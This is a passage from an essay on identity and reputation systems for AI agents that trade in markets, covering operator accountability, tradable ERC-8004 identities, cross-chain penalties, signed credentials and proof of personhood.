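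The developer should answer for faults that appear wherever people use the model, since only the developer can correct them. The person or company operating the agent is the best candidate to answer for most other conduct. The operator chooses the agent's instructions, receives the money and usually outlasts any one copy, so a bad record can harm it. The record should still include the model version, because good work by last month's version may be weak evidence of how its replacement will perform. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, software version, payment account, permitted tasks and past behaviour.

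ERC-8004 ties a record only loosely to the agent that earned it. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record and then run a different agent under the same name. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that an agent need not perform the same way after a sale. But Friedman and Resnick mention a model in which people who can sell their names keep behaving well until they leave, because a good name fetches a price. Flagging every change of owner and giving earlier ratings less weight would keep some of that incentive and still warn customers.

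*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, aims to stop agents from escaping a bad record. An agent could link its registrations on several blockchains to one main account, and penalties would stay with that account even after the agent dropped the registration where it had misbehaved. But unless something stops the owner from opening a new main account, the owner can still escape the penalties by starting over under a new name.

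### Credentials and proof of personhood

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a more complete set of identity tools for markets in which agents trade with one another. They didn't build or test such a market. Each agent would have a decentralised identifier, a name that its owner controls with a cryptographic key. A marketplace could then issue the agent a signed credential confirming, for example, that it had completed a sale. Later customers could check the signature, but they would accept the credential only if they trusted the marketplace.

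Such credentials are hard to forge, and they tie ratings to real transactions, unlike most ratings in ERC-8004. But the agent holds its own credentials and has no reason to show an unfavourable one, so a customer also needs a list of complaints or cancelled credentials that the agent can't hide. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators could cancel credentials and perhaps ban trade with unregistered agents.

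One kind of identifier suits disposable agents because anyone can create it without registering. That is convenient for temporary tasks, but when names are this easy to replace, newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have earned trust. An agent with such a name would need to rely on its operator's reputation.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend proof of personhood, which shows that a unique human is behind an account, to stop one person from posing as many. One existing system relies on a person's connections to people it has already verified, and another scans the iris. They mainly want to use proof of personhood to distribute benefits fairly, such as a basic income in a local digital currency. It could also protect ratings if all the agents one person runs counted as a single reviewer. Companies would need a similar check, since one person may be able to register several companies.

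Linking every agent to a person or company doesn't have to reveal the owner's identity publicly. Friedman and Resnick's blind signatures would let an operator prove that it has only one name in a marketplace without revealing which one. But someone still has to detect when the same operator applies twice, which requires the kind of central authority that designers of open registries hoped to avoid.
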